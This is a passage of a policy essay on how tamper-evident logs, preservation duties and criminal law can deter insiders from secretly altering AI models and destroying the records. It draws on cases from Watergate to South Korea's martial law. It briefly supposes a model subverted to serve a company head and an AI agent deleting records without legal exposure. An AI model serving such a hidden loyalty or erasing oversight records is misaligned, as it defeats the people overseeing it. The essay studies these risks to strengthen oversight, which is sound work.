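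## Legal liability for bypassing a safeguard or destroying its records

An approver who signs an unlawful order takes a legal risk, and so does an administrator who deletes the record of it. A safeguard can be worth having even though an insider can override it, because hiding the override may be a separate crime.

### A second offence that is easier to prove

If prosecutors suspect that a company head has given a model a secret loyalty, they have to show what she changed, that she meant the model to serve her, and that this broke a law. Experts may disagree about what she changed, and lawyers about whether it was illegal. It is much simpler to show that an administrator deleted four hours of access records the morning after a federal agency asked for them.

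The broadest American law on the subject, section 1519 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who knowingly destroys, alters, conceals or falsifies a record in order to impede a matter within a federal agency's jurisdiction. The maximum sentence is 20 years. The section also covers acts "in relation to or contemplation of" such a matter, so it can apply even if the agency hasn't opened an investigation. Prosecutors don't have to prove the misconduct that the record would have revealed.

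Whether this deters an insider depends partly on what outsiders hold. Suppose prosecutors have a 60 per cent chance of convicting her of the original offence if the records survive, and 10 per cent if they don't. Destroying records brings another ten years in prison if prosecutors can prove it. Their chance of doing so is 10 per cent if outsiders hold nothing and 60 per cent if they hold either the log's hashes or a full copy. With these invented figures, she can expect the following average number of years in prison:

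| What she does, and what outsiders hold | Original offence carries 10 years | Original offence carries 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the records alone | 6 | 18 |
| Destroys them; outsiders hold nothing | 2 | 4 |
| Destroys them; outsiders hold hashes | 7 | 9 |
| Destroys them; outsiders hold a full copy | 12 | 24 |

For the lesser offence, hashes are enough to make destroying the records worse for her than keeping them. For the graver one, destroying them still halves her expected sentence. Raising the penalty for destruction to 20 years would not deter her, because her expected sentence would be 15 years (3 + 12), still less than the 18 she faces if she keeps them. Only a full copy would deter her, because she would then gain nothing by destroying the records. A separate offence of destroying records therefore works best against moderately serious misconduct, and is unlikely to deter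 someone planning to seize a state.

### What a court may presume about missing records

In a civil case, a court can sometimes presume that a missing record was unfavourable to the party that lost it. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) has governed this for electronic records in US federal courts since December 2015. Gregory Joseph's *Rule 37(e)* (2015) explains that the rule applies only if the party had a duty to keep the record because litigation was pending or reasonably foreseeable. The party must also have failed to take reasonable steps to keep the record, and nobody can restore or replace it.

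If the loss harms the other side, the court may do what is necessary to cure that harm. It may impose the harshest measures only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The court may then presume that the record was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the case against the party. Several appeals courts used to allow the presumption for mere negligence, but the rule ended that for electronic records.

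Judges usually have to infer intent because it is hard to prove. *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific "Intent to Deprive" Requirement* (Allman, 2024) lists the clues they use, such as when and how someone deleted the data, and why other data survived. An executive at the headset maker Plantronics deleted emails and urged others to do the same, and the judge told the jury that it could presume the emails would have hurt the company. In a case against Actelion, a drug company, the judge found it "just as likely" that someone had approved a deletion through inattention, so the presumption was unavailable.

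A company head will prefer the second explanation, that the records were lost by accident. A tamper-evident log makes this less believable, because it can show that the missing entries begin just before she opened the model's files and end just after she closed them. Forgetting to renew a storage contract would not delete data so selectively.

If an outside copy survives, the record is not lost, and Joseph points out that the court then cannot impose any of this rule's sanctions, although it may have other powers to punish the attempt to destroy it. The other side hardly needs a presumption when it has the record itself, so the presumption is more useful where outsiders hold only hashes.

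All of this assumes a duty to keep the record. Rule 37(e) does not create that duty, and a company that wipes its access records every night may do nothing wrong if nobody foresees a lawsuit. Some laws do create one for particular trades. Accountants who audit listed American companies must keep their working papers for five years, and the U.S. Code allows up to ten years in prison for wilfully failing to do so. Joseph adds that a court may have reason to infer intent when a party ignores a separate duty that it knew about and usually honoured. A board can use this by adopting a fixed rule, such as keeping all access records for five years, well before anyone has something to hide.

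### Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting scandal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005) recounts how the firm's staff destroyed documents that autumn. On 9 October, Nancy Temple, one of the firm's lawyers, noted that an investigation by the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission was "highly probable". The next day, a partner urged 89 employees to follow the firm's policy on discarding documents. He said it would be "great" if they destroyed something under the policy and a lawsuit arrived a day later.

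On 23 October David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, told his team to comply with the policy, and they began shredding and deleting on a large scale. The policy forbade destroying anything related to threatened litigation. Three days later another partner saw Duncan shredding and warned him that this wasn't the best time for it. The team kept destroying documents until the SEC subpoenaed the firm on 8 November. The next day Duncan's secretary relayed his instruction by email: "No more shredding".

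Prosecutors indicted Arthur Andersen in March 2002 for corruptly persuading its employees to withhold and alter documents, and a jury convicted the firm that June. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction in May 2005. The trial judge had told jurors that they could convict even if the firm sincerely believed its conduct was lawful, and had let them think that no link to a particular proceeding was necessary. The Court held that the crime required consciousness of wrongdoing. A perfect log of every deletion would not have settled whether the people at Andersen knew they were doing wrong.

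By the time Andersen won its appeal, its U.S. staff had fallen from about 28,000 to about 200. Clients had begun leaving before the verdict, and the firm gave up auditing public companies at the end of August 2002. The trial court sentenced it to a $500,000 fine and five years' probation.

The firm's collapse did far more damage than the legal penalty, and the reversal did not undo it. This offers some hope that evidence will deter leaders whom courts are slow to punish. But an auditor depends almost entirely on its reputation and needs a regulator's permission to work. A company head whose customers depend on her models may keep those customers through a scandal, and a president with a loyal party may stay in office. The collapse also mostly hurt employees who had not shredded anything.

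Congress responded to the Andersen case in 2002 with sections 1519 and 1512(c). Section 1512(c) is aimed at people who destroy documents themselves, whereas the law prosecutors had used to charge Andersen covered only those who persuaded others to do it.

### Why the administrator has more to fear

A company head can order records deleted in a conversation that leaves no trace, while the administrator who carries out the order has to log in under his own name. Section 1519 covers both of them, but the login makes the administrator easier to convict, and prosecutors can offer him a lighter sentence for testifying against the company head.

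An administrator who helps a leader bypass a safeguard or destroy its records gains much less from it than she does. Suppose she offers him a $100,000 bonus, and a conviction would cost him the equivalent of $2 million in lost earnings, legal fees and years in prison. A 5 per cent chance of conviction is then an expected loss of $100,000, which cancels the bonus. If an outside copy of the records raises that chance to 30 per cent, she has to offer him more than $600,000, and a payment of that size to an administrator is likely to attract attention. She might gain control of the company or of something larger, so the same risk might not deter her. The law can therefore restrain a leader who has little fear of it mainly by deterring the people whose help she needs.

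The mechanism depends on helpers understanding what they are doing. The safest helper for the company head is one who thinks the deletion is routine, because that helper has no criminal intent and no reason to refuse. At Andersen, the instruction was to follow the document policy. The Supreme Court observed that a manager who tells employees to comply with a valid policy of this kind ordinarily does nothing wrong.

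Andersen's staff kept destroying documents for over two weeks after Duncan's meeting, although the firm's lawyer expected an investigation and colleagues had raised doubts. They stopped within a day of the subpoena. One case proves little, but it suggests that people helping to destroy records respond more to a formal demand than to a general sense that trouble is coming. A board that suspects tampering should therefore send a written order to preserve the records to every administrator by name, not only to the company head, so that none of them can easily claim he thought a later deletion was routine.

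A company head who wants records deleted may also need a lawyer to say that the deletion is proper. A lawyer who says this knowing it is false risks prosecution and the loss of their career. An AI agent that deletes the records faces neither risk, which is another reason to require a named person to approve deletions.

### Acts that may not be crimes

The law on destroying records is clearer than the law on altering a model. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to charge someone who subverts a model under the Economic Espionage Act if a foreign government is involved, and otherwise under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. As far as they know, nobody has tested the hacking law against an employee who subverts a model through access the company gave them.

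The employee would have a serious defence. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in exchange for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. Prosecutors might still argue that a hidden change damages the model without authorisation, which is a separate offence under the same law. But if the company head decides what is authorised, she can authorise herself. The board can weaken this defence by stating in writing that nobody, including the chief executive, may alter a model without its approval.

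Another ruling narrowed section 1512(c), part of which punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs" an official proceeding. The Congressional Research Service's *Fischer v. United States* (2024), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the case of a man charged over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that this part covers only impairing the records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding.

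The section still covers deleting or falsifying a record, which limits the damage to tamper evidence. A leader who blocks a proceeding by other means, such as sending a crowd to interrupt it, is now harder to charge under this section, though other laws may apply. Courts generally require an official proceeding to be more formal than a mere investigation, and the definition covers federal courts, grand juries, agencies and Congress, so a company's internal inquiry doesn't qualify. Someone who deletes records only to deceive her own board may have broken her contract and her duties to shareholders without committing this crime.

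### Immunity and pardons

An American president has much stronger protection. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution for using powers that the Constitution gives to the president alone. He has at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and prosecutors can overcome it only by showing that the charge would not intrude on the functions of the executive branch. He has no immunity for unofficial acts.

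The case concerned Donald Trump's attempts to overturn the 2020 election. The indictment alleged that he had pressed the Justice Department to conduct sham investigations and repeatedly threatened to replace the acting attorney general, who resisted. The Court held that he was absolutely immune for his discussions with Justice Department officials, even if the investigations were shams. A president who repeated Nixon's order to dismiss a special prosecutor would probably also be immune for that order.

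The ruling also limits the use of evidence in two ways. Courts may not ask about a president's motives when they decide whether an act was official, so proof of a corrupt purpose doesn't help prosecutors at that stage. Prosecutors also cannot use testimony or private records from the president or his advisers to examine immune acts, even at a trial for other acts. Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined most of the majority's opinion but not this part. Prosecutors might therefore be unable to show a log to a jury even if every attempt to erase it failed. Congress may still use the log in an impeachment, and the Court noted that it has consistently rejected presidents' claims of absolute immunity from demands for evidence.

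This immunity protects the president but not the administrator who deletes the file. But a president can promise to pardon him, and the Court described the pardon power as beyond Congress's control. In the earlier example, the administrator wanted more than $600,000 because he faced a 30 per cent chance of conviction. If he thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the president can and will pardon him, his chance of an unpardoned conviction falls to 6 per cent, and he will do it for a little over $120,000.

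A president can pardon only offences that somebody has already committed, so a helper who is promised a pardon beforehand has to trust that the president will still be in office and will keep his word when it is no longer in his interest. A pardon also covers only federal crimes, so the helper could still face civil suits, and state prosecution if the act also broke state law. A company head can't pardon anybody, but she can promise to pay an employee's legal costs, and a friendly president could pardon them both.

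### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two American states have passed laws that make some AI companies report on themselves. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations.

Such a developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased models from unauthorised changes by people inside the company. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models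 internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The law also protects whistleblowers.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But unauthorised access or changes to a model count as a critical incident only if they cause death or bodily injury. The company head's overnight alteration would normally not qualify, and she would say it was authorised anyway.

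The ban on false statements is more useful against her. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, and a large developer also may not make one about its compliance with its own framework. Suppose the framework promises that two people must approve every change to a model. If she makes a change alone and the company reports full compliance, the company has broken the law twice, and the outside copy of the access record proves both breaches. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That may protect a spokesman who didn't know about the change, but it probably would not protect her company if she wrote the statement.

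SB 53's record-keeping rules have large gaps. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law does not require it to log who opens a model's files. A developer can also limit its liability by promising little in its framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of a company large enough to owe these duties. The company pays the fine, so an administrator who helps to break the framework faces no personal fine under SB 53. Section 1519 may not fill the gap, because it protects federal matters and not those of a California office.

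New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to bring the two laws closer. It requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

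### Leaving the leader a way out

Exposure can also make a leader more dangerous. A record she knows she can't destroy could deter her from starting, but once she has taken the first step, she may conclude that she will go to prison unless she finishes.

The best evidence for this worry comes from the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric's research on leaders responsible for atrocities. These leaders used to be about as likely as others to go into exile. In October 1998, British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile, in London, which showed that retiring abroad was no longer safe. Krcmaric finds that leaders responsible for atrocities have since been about six times less likely than others to go into exile. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), he argues that they fight on for longer instead, but also that the threat of prosecution discourages leaders from committing atrocities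 in the first place.

These patterns come from a fairly small number of rulers, many of them in civil wars, and a company head who loses her job does not face armed opponents. But the two effects he describes probably apply to any insider. Harsh, certain punishment deters people from wrongdoing, but it also gives those who have already started a reason to continue.

Suppose the insider gains 100 points if she succeeds and loses 100 if she receives the full penalty. There is an even chance that someone exposes her partway through. If nobody does, she succeeds four times in five, for an average gain of 60 points (80 − 20). If she is exposed and continues anyway, she succeeds one time in ten, for an average loss of 80 points (10 − 90). Before she starts, the whole attempt is therefore worth −10 points on average, so she should not make it.

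Some leaders will start anyway because they overestimate their chances or don't know about the record. Once exposed, such a leader faces an average penalty of 80 points if she presses on, so she will stop if the penalty for giving up is lower than that, but not if it is the full 100. With these numbers, however, a penalty for giving up below 60 would make the attempt worthwhile from the beginning. The board should therefore set it between 60 and 80, which might mean that she loses her position and most of her shares but the company doesn't sue her for the rest.

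No such compromise exists if exposure barely lowers her chance of success. If she still had a 30% chance of success after being exposed, she would lose only 40 points on average by continuing, and the expected value of the whole attempt would be 10 points at the outset. She would then start regardless of the terms for retreating, so the board would need a barrier that she cannot remove.

The offer also has to be believable. A board can promise not to sue, but it can't bind a prosecutor, and Pinochet's arrest showed that one country's promise may not hold in another. The terms should require the leader to stop before any irreversible step, restore what she changed and hand over the records intact. Helpers should get better terms than the leader, and the first to come forward should get the best. That gives each helper a reason to report the plan before a colleague does, while there is still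 time to stop it.

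## What happened when insiders erased the traces

In three American scandals and one South Korean one, somebody had already destroyed records by the time investigators asked a leader for them. A whistleblower alleges that something similar happened at an American labour agency in 2025. In each case the outcome depended on who controlled the record, whether another copy existed, and what the people who noticed the loss could do.

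### The gap in Nixon's tape

On 20 June 1972, three days after police arrested the Watergate burglars, Richard Nixon discussed the break-in with his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. Nixon's hidden microphones recorded the conversation. In November 1973 his lawyers told Judge John Sirica that eighteen and a half minutes of the tape contained only a buzz. Until then Nixon and a few of his staff had kept the tape.

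Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, testified that she might have caused about five minutes of the gap. She said the telephone rang while she was transcribing the tape, and she thought she had pressed the record button by mistake and kept her foot on the pedal that ran the machine.

Six experts chosen jointly by the White House and the special prosecutor examined the tape for the court. A recorder like the one Woods used leaves small magnetic marks on the tape when it starts and stops recording. The panel made these marks visible with a fluid containing fine magnetic particles. It found that somebody had erased the conversation in at least five separate segments and worked the keys by hand each time, which a foot resting on a pedal could not do. The erased stretch had once held speech, but the panel could not recover any of it.

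The panel didn't say who had erased the traces. Prosecutors concluded that only a handful of people could have done so, but lacked the evidence to charge any of them.

There was no second recording. Haldeman's handwritten notes survived, and they show that he and Nixon had discussed the break-in and a public relations counter-attack. Nixon also had thousands of hours of other tapes. On one from 23 June 1972, he approved a plan to have the CIA ask the FBI to drop its investigation, and he lost most of his remaining support in Congress when that tape was released in August 1974. He could not have quietly destroyed the whole collection, because an aide had revealed its existence to the Senate in July 1973.

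### Deleted messages in the Iran-Contra affair

In November 1986 John Poindexter, Ronald Reagan's national security adviser, and Oliver North, who worked for him, deleted more than 5,700 messages from the White House's email system. They had helped run secret arms sales to Iran and used some of the proceeds to support the Contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, although Congress had restricted such aid. As the story came out, North and his secretary also shredded papers.

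Oliver North and John Poindexter could each delete messages from their own accounts, but neither ran the computers. A separate office copied the system to backup tapes, and its staff set aside the tapes from November 1986 instead of reusing them. Investigators recovered the messages, and a commission Reagan had appointed quoted them at length in its report of February 1987. North later told Congress that he had believed deleted messages were gone for good.

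The backup office was part of the White House, so it lacked the independence of an outside firm. Its backups still preserved the evidence because the two men had apparently not thought about them. A more careful insider would have asked about backups first. Poindexter might have been able to order the tapes wiped, but a technician would have had to carry out a very suspicious order during an inquiry.

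Juries convicted both men, and one of North's three convictions was for altering and destroying official documents. An appeals court set the verdicts aside because the men had testified to Congress under a promise that prosecutors would not use their testimony against them, and it might have influenced the witnesses at their trials. The public had learned what happened from the recovered messages, but neither man went to prison.

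### The CIA's interrogation videotapes

In 2002 CIA officers made 92 videotapes at a secret prison in Thailand. Most showed the detention and interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, a suspected al-Qaeda figure whom interrogators waterboarded. In November 2005 Jose Rodriguez, the head of the agency's clandestine service, ordered officers to destroy the tapes, which were the only copies.

Rodriguez later said that he wanted to protect the officers whose faces appeared on the tapes. According to an internal email written the day after the tapes were destroyed, he also thought that destroying them would cause far less outrage than letting the public see them. Nixon had made much the same calculation when he accepted a public outcry rather than hand over his recordings.

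The public first heard about the destruction in December 2007. John Durham, a federal prosecutor, then investigated for nearly three years, and in November 2010 the Justice Department announced that it would not bring charges over the destruction. The usual time limit for such a prosecution is five years, and more than two of those had passed before the public knew.

The agency's inspector general had sent staff to watch the tapes in May 2003. They compared the tapes with written logs and cables and found that 11 tapes were blank and that 21 hours of interrogation, including two waterboarding sessions, were missing. The inspector general's report of these findings survived the destruction of the tapes.

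The destruction also led the Senate's intelligence committee to read cables about the interrogations on the missing tapes. The committee then studied the whole detention programme and published a summary of about 500 pages in December 2014. Rodriguez kept the pictures from the public, but the agency received far more scrutiny than it might have if he had left the tapes in the safe.

### South Korea's secure phones

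South Korea's Presidential Security Service issues encrypted "secure phones" to senior officials. On 6 December 2024, three days after President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, someone remotely deleted data from three of these phones. They belonged to Yoon, Seoul police chief Kim Bong-sik, and Hong Jang-won, a deputy director of the National Intelligence Service. Hong said that Yoon had called him on the night of martial law and told him to round up politicians.

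Police announced in May 2025 that they had found signs of the deletion in the records of the server that ran the phones. The Asia Business Daily's *Police Complete Acquisition of Secure Phone Server in Insurrection Case* quotes an investigator who compared the deletion to a factory reset of an ordinary phone. By 29 May the police had the server's call records and related data from 1 March 2024 onwards.

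The server held a second record, but it belonged to the same service that police suspected of wiping the phones. The service handed it over voluntarily only after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. If Yoon had survived his impeachment, the police might still not have it.

Prosecutors charged Park Jong-jun, the service's former chief, with destroying evidence, but a trial court acquitted him on 21 May 2026. News media had shown Hong's phone screen, including an account ID, and the judges treated this as a security incident. According to Financial News' *Former PSS chief Park Jong-jun acquitted in first trial* (2026), they accepted that deleting accounts was the most effective response the service had considered. They also noted that Park had not cooperated when his deputy asked him to delete military commanders' data.

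Yoon had told Park to delete the data of phone users outside the service. The Asia Business Daily's *Park Jongjun, Former Presidential Security Chief, Acquitted in First Trial* reports that Park effectively refused, saying the data would be deleted automatically. The court counted this in his favour. It also reasoned that if Park had meant to destroy evidence, he would have wiped more phones, such as the national police chief's.

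The Seoul High Court overturned the acquittal on 14 October 2026 and sentenced Park to a year in prison. Lee Chang-hoon (2026) gives the judges' reasons in the Korean-language article *Former Security Chief Park Jong-jun Gets One Year on Appeal*. Park said he had not known that deleting the accounts would erase the data, but a department head had told him it would after his staff tested the procedure. The judges also found that the intelligence service's director had supplied the pretext of a security incident by treating Hong as missing and out of contact, and that Park had approved the deletion on that basis. They found no sign that Park had led the effort, which is partly why he got less than the three years prosecutors wanted.

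As in the Arthur Andersen case, a record of the deletions could not show what the person responsible had understood. The High Court relied on the report from Park's subordinate to establish that. An insider who wants to plead ignorance later has to avoid being briefed beforehand.

Park is also fighting a longer sentence for obstructing Yoon's arrest. An appeals court reduced it from four years to three in October, according to Seoul Shinmun's Korean-language report *Former Security Chief Park Jong-jun's Sentence Cut on Appeal* (2026).

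Yoon's officials also destroyed a paper record, a false proclamation they had produced after the event to hide that he had skipped the proper procedure. JURIST's *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol sentenced to five years* (2026) reports that a trial court gave Yoon five years in prison in January 2026 for document fabrication, obstructing his arrest and related offences. An appeals court raised the sentence to seven years, and the Supreme Court upheld it in July. ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) lists the destruction of the false proclamation among the findings.

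Han Duck-soo, the former prime minister, signed the false proclamation and later told an official to destroy it. In November the Supreme Court upheld his convictions for both acts but sent other parts of his case back for retrial (Xinhua, *S. Korea's top court overturns ruling, orders retrial*, 2026). Kim Yong-hyun, the defence minister, told an aide to destroy documents as soon as martial law ended. A trial court sentenced him to three years for this and for passing a secure phone to a former intelligence commander who was not authorised to have it. His lawyers said they would appeal (The Asia Business Daily, *Former Minister Kim Yonghyun Sentenced to 3 Years in First Trial*).

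These terms are short compared with those for the acts the records might have proved, so they would hardly deter someone facing the longer ones. Yoon received a life sentence in February 2026 for leading an insurrection, which he has appealed (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026). On 4 December an appeals court gave Yoon and Kim 23 years each, down from 30, for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law (The Korea Times, *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges*, 2026).

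### The National Labor Relations Board

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) is a small American agency that handles complaints about unfair treatment of workers. Its files include confidential information about people trying to form unions. The dispute at the agency concerns the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an initiative President Trump created in January 2025 to cut costs and modernise government systems. Investigators have not settled whether anyone at the agency erased traces.

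Daniel Berulis, who worked in the agency's IT department, made his allegations to Congress in April 2025. As NPR reported, he said DOGE staff had arrived in March and, according to his colleagues, had demanded accounts with almost unlimited power to read, copy and alter data. When an IT worker suggested setting up the accounts so the agency could track their use, managers told the IT staff to keep out of DOGE's way. Berulis also said he found monitoring tools switched off by hand and saw an unusual surge of data leaving the network. He said he did not know what DOGE wanted with the data.

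The agency denied this. A spokesman told NPR that DOGE had not asked for or received access to its systems, and that the agency had looked into Berulis's concerns and found no breach.

A year later the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (2026). The audit covered 16 April to 25 July 2025, when two DOGE staff members were formally on loan to the labor board. Both asked for access to seven personnel systems. The board approved two of the requests, but its officials said the pair never collected their laptops. The auditors checked the sign-in logs of the main accounts the two would have needed to reach the other systems and found no sign-ins.

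This finding neither contradicts nor supports Berulis, because his allegations concern March and early April. GAO left out that period to avoid overlapping with an investigation by the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog.

Officials said they had deleted the pair's accounts on the individual systems in August 2025, after the loan ended and before GAO asked to see them. The auditors therefore could not check how much access those accounts had allowed and had to rely on the agency's statements and paperwork. According to the paperwork, one of the two staff members could create user accounts and purge documents in the system that held employees' files.

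beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), which reproduces part of an article from Wired, goes further than GAO did. It treats the deletion as having eliminated the records of what DOGE staff accessed and when. But the main accounts survived, and GAO used their logs to establish that nobody had signed in during the period it reviewed. What the auditors lost was a way to verify the level of access.

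The inspector general's investigation began by May 2025. NPR (2025) reported that the inspector general had refused a news outlet's request for records because the investigation was open. It was still open in July 2026, according to beSpacific. The NLRB Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists five open investigations at the end of March without naming their subjects, and contains no findings about DOGE.

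The same report shows why an answer may be hard to get. In August 2025 auditors recommended that the agency bring its computer event logging up to the federal standard, and by the end of March 2026 it had not done so. The agency also accepted a $600,000 cut to the inspector general's budget. The inspector general objected that the cut would leave her unable to maintain sufficient oversight, although she reported no attempt to use the budget to interfere with her independence. If someone did switch off monitoring in March 2025, as Berulis alleges, the missing log entries were never created, so no investigator can recover them.

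### The five cases compared

| Case | Who controlled the record | What else survived | How the loss came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon's tape | Nixon and a few staff | Haldeman's notes and other tapes | Nixon's lawyers told a judge | No charges over the gap |
| Iran-Contra messages | The two officials, except for the backups | Full backup tapes | Investigators searched the backups | Two men convicted; appeals court set both verdicts aside |
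| CIA videotapes | The clandestine service | Cables, logs and the inspector general's report | Press inquiries, two years later | No charges; a long Senate study |
| South Korean phones | The security service | Server records held by the same service | Police analysed the server, five months later | Security chief acquitted, then sentenced to a year on appeal |
| NLRB accounts (disputed) | The agency | Sign-in logs of the main accounts | Auditors asked to see the deleted accounts | No finding on the earlier allegations; inquiry open in July 2026 |

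Investigators learned the most when someone other than the insider who erased the records had kept a copy. In the White House case, they recovered the messages themselves from backups. In the other cases, they had to rely on notes, logs or testimony, which showed roughly what was missing but left more room for argument.

The copies did less to bring punishment. There was no lasting conviction for erasing Nixon's tape, the Iran-Contra messages or the CIA's videotapes, even though in two of these cases it was publicly known who had done it. South Korea's courts have been stricter, but Yoon had already lost power because he sent soldiers to parliament in front of television cameras and parliament voted him down.

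The surviving records didn't stop the original act either. North and Poindexter had been sending weapons to Iran for more than a year before anyone read the backups. In the model of deterrence, these records could raise only *r*, the chance of punishment afterwards, and not *d*, the chance of exposure in time.

### When a missing record is evidence

A gap in a record can be evidence even if nobody recovers the missing part. How strong that evidence is depends on how often records go missing when nobody has done anything wrong.

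Suppose an auditor finds that the company head's access records for one night are missing. Before he noticed the gap, he thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she had secretly altered a model that night. He also believes that records would go missing in 60 per cent of cases where the head is guilty and 2 per cent of cases where she is innocent. For 1,000 company heads in the same position, these invented rates give the following numbers:

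| | Records missing | Records intact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 guilty heads | 60 | 40 |
| 900 innocent heads, records normally kept | 18 | 882 |
| 900 innocent heads, records routinely deleted | 450 | 450 |

If the company normally keeps its records, 78 of the 1,000 heads have missing records, and 60 of those 78 are guilty. Missing records therefore raise the probability of guilt from 10 per cent to about 77 per cent. But if routine deletion removes the records of half the innocent heads, 510 heads have missing records and 60 of them are guilty, so the probability rises only to about 12 per cent.

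The strength of a gap as evidence depends on the ratio between the two rates. In the first case, a gap is 30 times as likely if the company is guilty as if it is innocent, and in the second it is only 1.2 times as likely. A company can therefore make a gap nearly worthless as evidence by losing many innocent records, without deleting anything incriminating.

Routine deletion also hurts an honest leader. Finding the night's entries intact lowers the probability that she is guilty from 10 per cent to about 4 per cent if the company normally keeps its records, but only to about 8 per cent if it routinely deletes them, because whether entries survive then depends partly on luck. A company head who expects false accusations therefore has good reason to want complete records.

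The auditor must decide which night matters before he looks for gaps. If each night has an independent 2 per cent chance of an innocent loss and he searches 100 nights, he has an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one gap even if the insider has done nothing. A gap on the night a model changed is much stronger evidence of tampering than a gap on a night he picked because it had one.

Details of the loss can make innocent explanations much less likely. Before the expert panel reported, Nixon's defenders could say that secretaries sometimes press the wrong button. But the panel found marks on the tape showing that the button had been pressed five times in a row, which is very unlikely to happen by accident.

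The two South Korean courts can be understood as disagreeing about how often an innocent security chief would wipe accounts after an ID appeared in the news. If that would happen often, the deletion is weak evidence of Park's intentions. The trial court thought the response reasonable, while the High Court saw the security incident as a pretext. The deleted accounts at the labour board are weak evidence because agencies ought to close the accounts of people who have left, so an innocent agency would probably have done the same.

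Even a very suspicious gap doesn't establish what was deleted or who deleted it. Someone may delete a record because it shows an affair or an embarrassing mistake, and an administrator may delete it to protect himself. The table gives the probability that the head committed a particular act only if the auditor's rate for innocent heads includes gaps made for these other reasons. He will probably forget some of them and so overestimate the probability that she is guilty.

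### Messages that delete themselves

The Standing's *DOGE used auto-deleting Signal chats for official business, evading federal records-retention law* (2026) summarises a Washington Post report on court documents from a lawsuit by the watchdog group American Oversight. The documents showed that DOGE staff routinely discussed restructuring agencies in Signal chats set to delete messages automatically after a certain time. A White House policy advised employees to preserve such messages but didn't require them to.

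If everyone in an office uses such a timer, messages are missing in nearly all guilty cases and nearly all innocent ones, so their absence doesn't change the auditor's 10 per cent estimate. The timer also saves a guilty insider from having to log in as an administrator the morning after or ask a reluctant colleague for help. Park could easily refuse Yoon's instruction because, as he told Yoon, the data would disappear anyway.

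Timers that delete messages have legitimate uses. They limit what a thief can read on a stolen phone, and people speak more freely when they don't expect a lawyer to read their messages years later. A company that kept every message forever would also build up a large store of personal information that could be stolen. The case for keeping messages is strongest for a small group of people and subjects, such as decisions by senior staff to change a model.

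A change to the timer can be informative even when the missing messages are not. Suppose that in the week before a model changes, 20 per cent of guilty heads and 1 per cent of innocent ones switch from keeping messages for a year to deleting them after a day. Among the same 1,000 heads, 20 guilty ones and 9 innocent ones switch, so a head who switched has about a 69 per cent chance of being guilty. Signal posts a notice in the chat showing which member changed the timer. The notice is of little use to the board if everyone in the chat is helping the head, or if it disappears along with the messages.

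If a company requires senior staff to keep official messages, and nearly all of them comply, messages will rarely go missing for innocent reasons, so a gap becomes suspicious again. Merely advising staff to keep messages does not have this effect, because plenty of innocent people will ignore the advice. To find out how many do, the company would have to check compliance regularly, while nobody is under suspicion.

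### The erasures that nobody noticed

All five cases are known because somebody noticed something missing or alleged interference with a record. An insider who erased a record, every copy of it and every sign of the erasure would not appear in any such list. The historical record would look the same whether outsiders noticed every erasure and there were only five, or noticed one in a hundred and there were about 500.

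The cases also leave out the best successes of tamper evidence. A leader who does not tamper with a model because she knows about an outside copy produces no scandal or court case. Since the worst failures are missing too, nobody can work out a rate of detection or deterrence from these cases.

The known cases are also unusual because they come from democracies with independent courts, a free press and legislatures that could demand documents. Several of the insiders had already lost power or were losing it when investigators obtained the evidence. Erasures by leaders who stayed in control are much less likely to be discovered, but they matter most for guarding against a seizure of power.

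The cases can still show what is possible. One forgotten backup was enough to restore thousands of messages, and experts could tell a deliberate erasure from an accident without recovering any of the erased content. The cases also disprove some hopeful assumptions, such as the idea that prosecutors will charge an official who openly orders the destruction of evidence.

A company has to test its detection rate to know it. The board could have a trusted engineer delete 50 entries from the access record at random times, without telling the auditor. If the auditor notices 45 of them, he catches about 90 per cent of deletions by someone with that engineer's skill and access. The rate would probably be lower for the company head, since she has options the engineer lacks, such as telling the auditor that a gap is a known fault and asking him to leave it out of his report.

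## Who must receive the evidence

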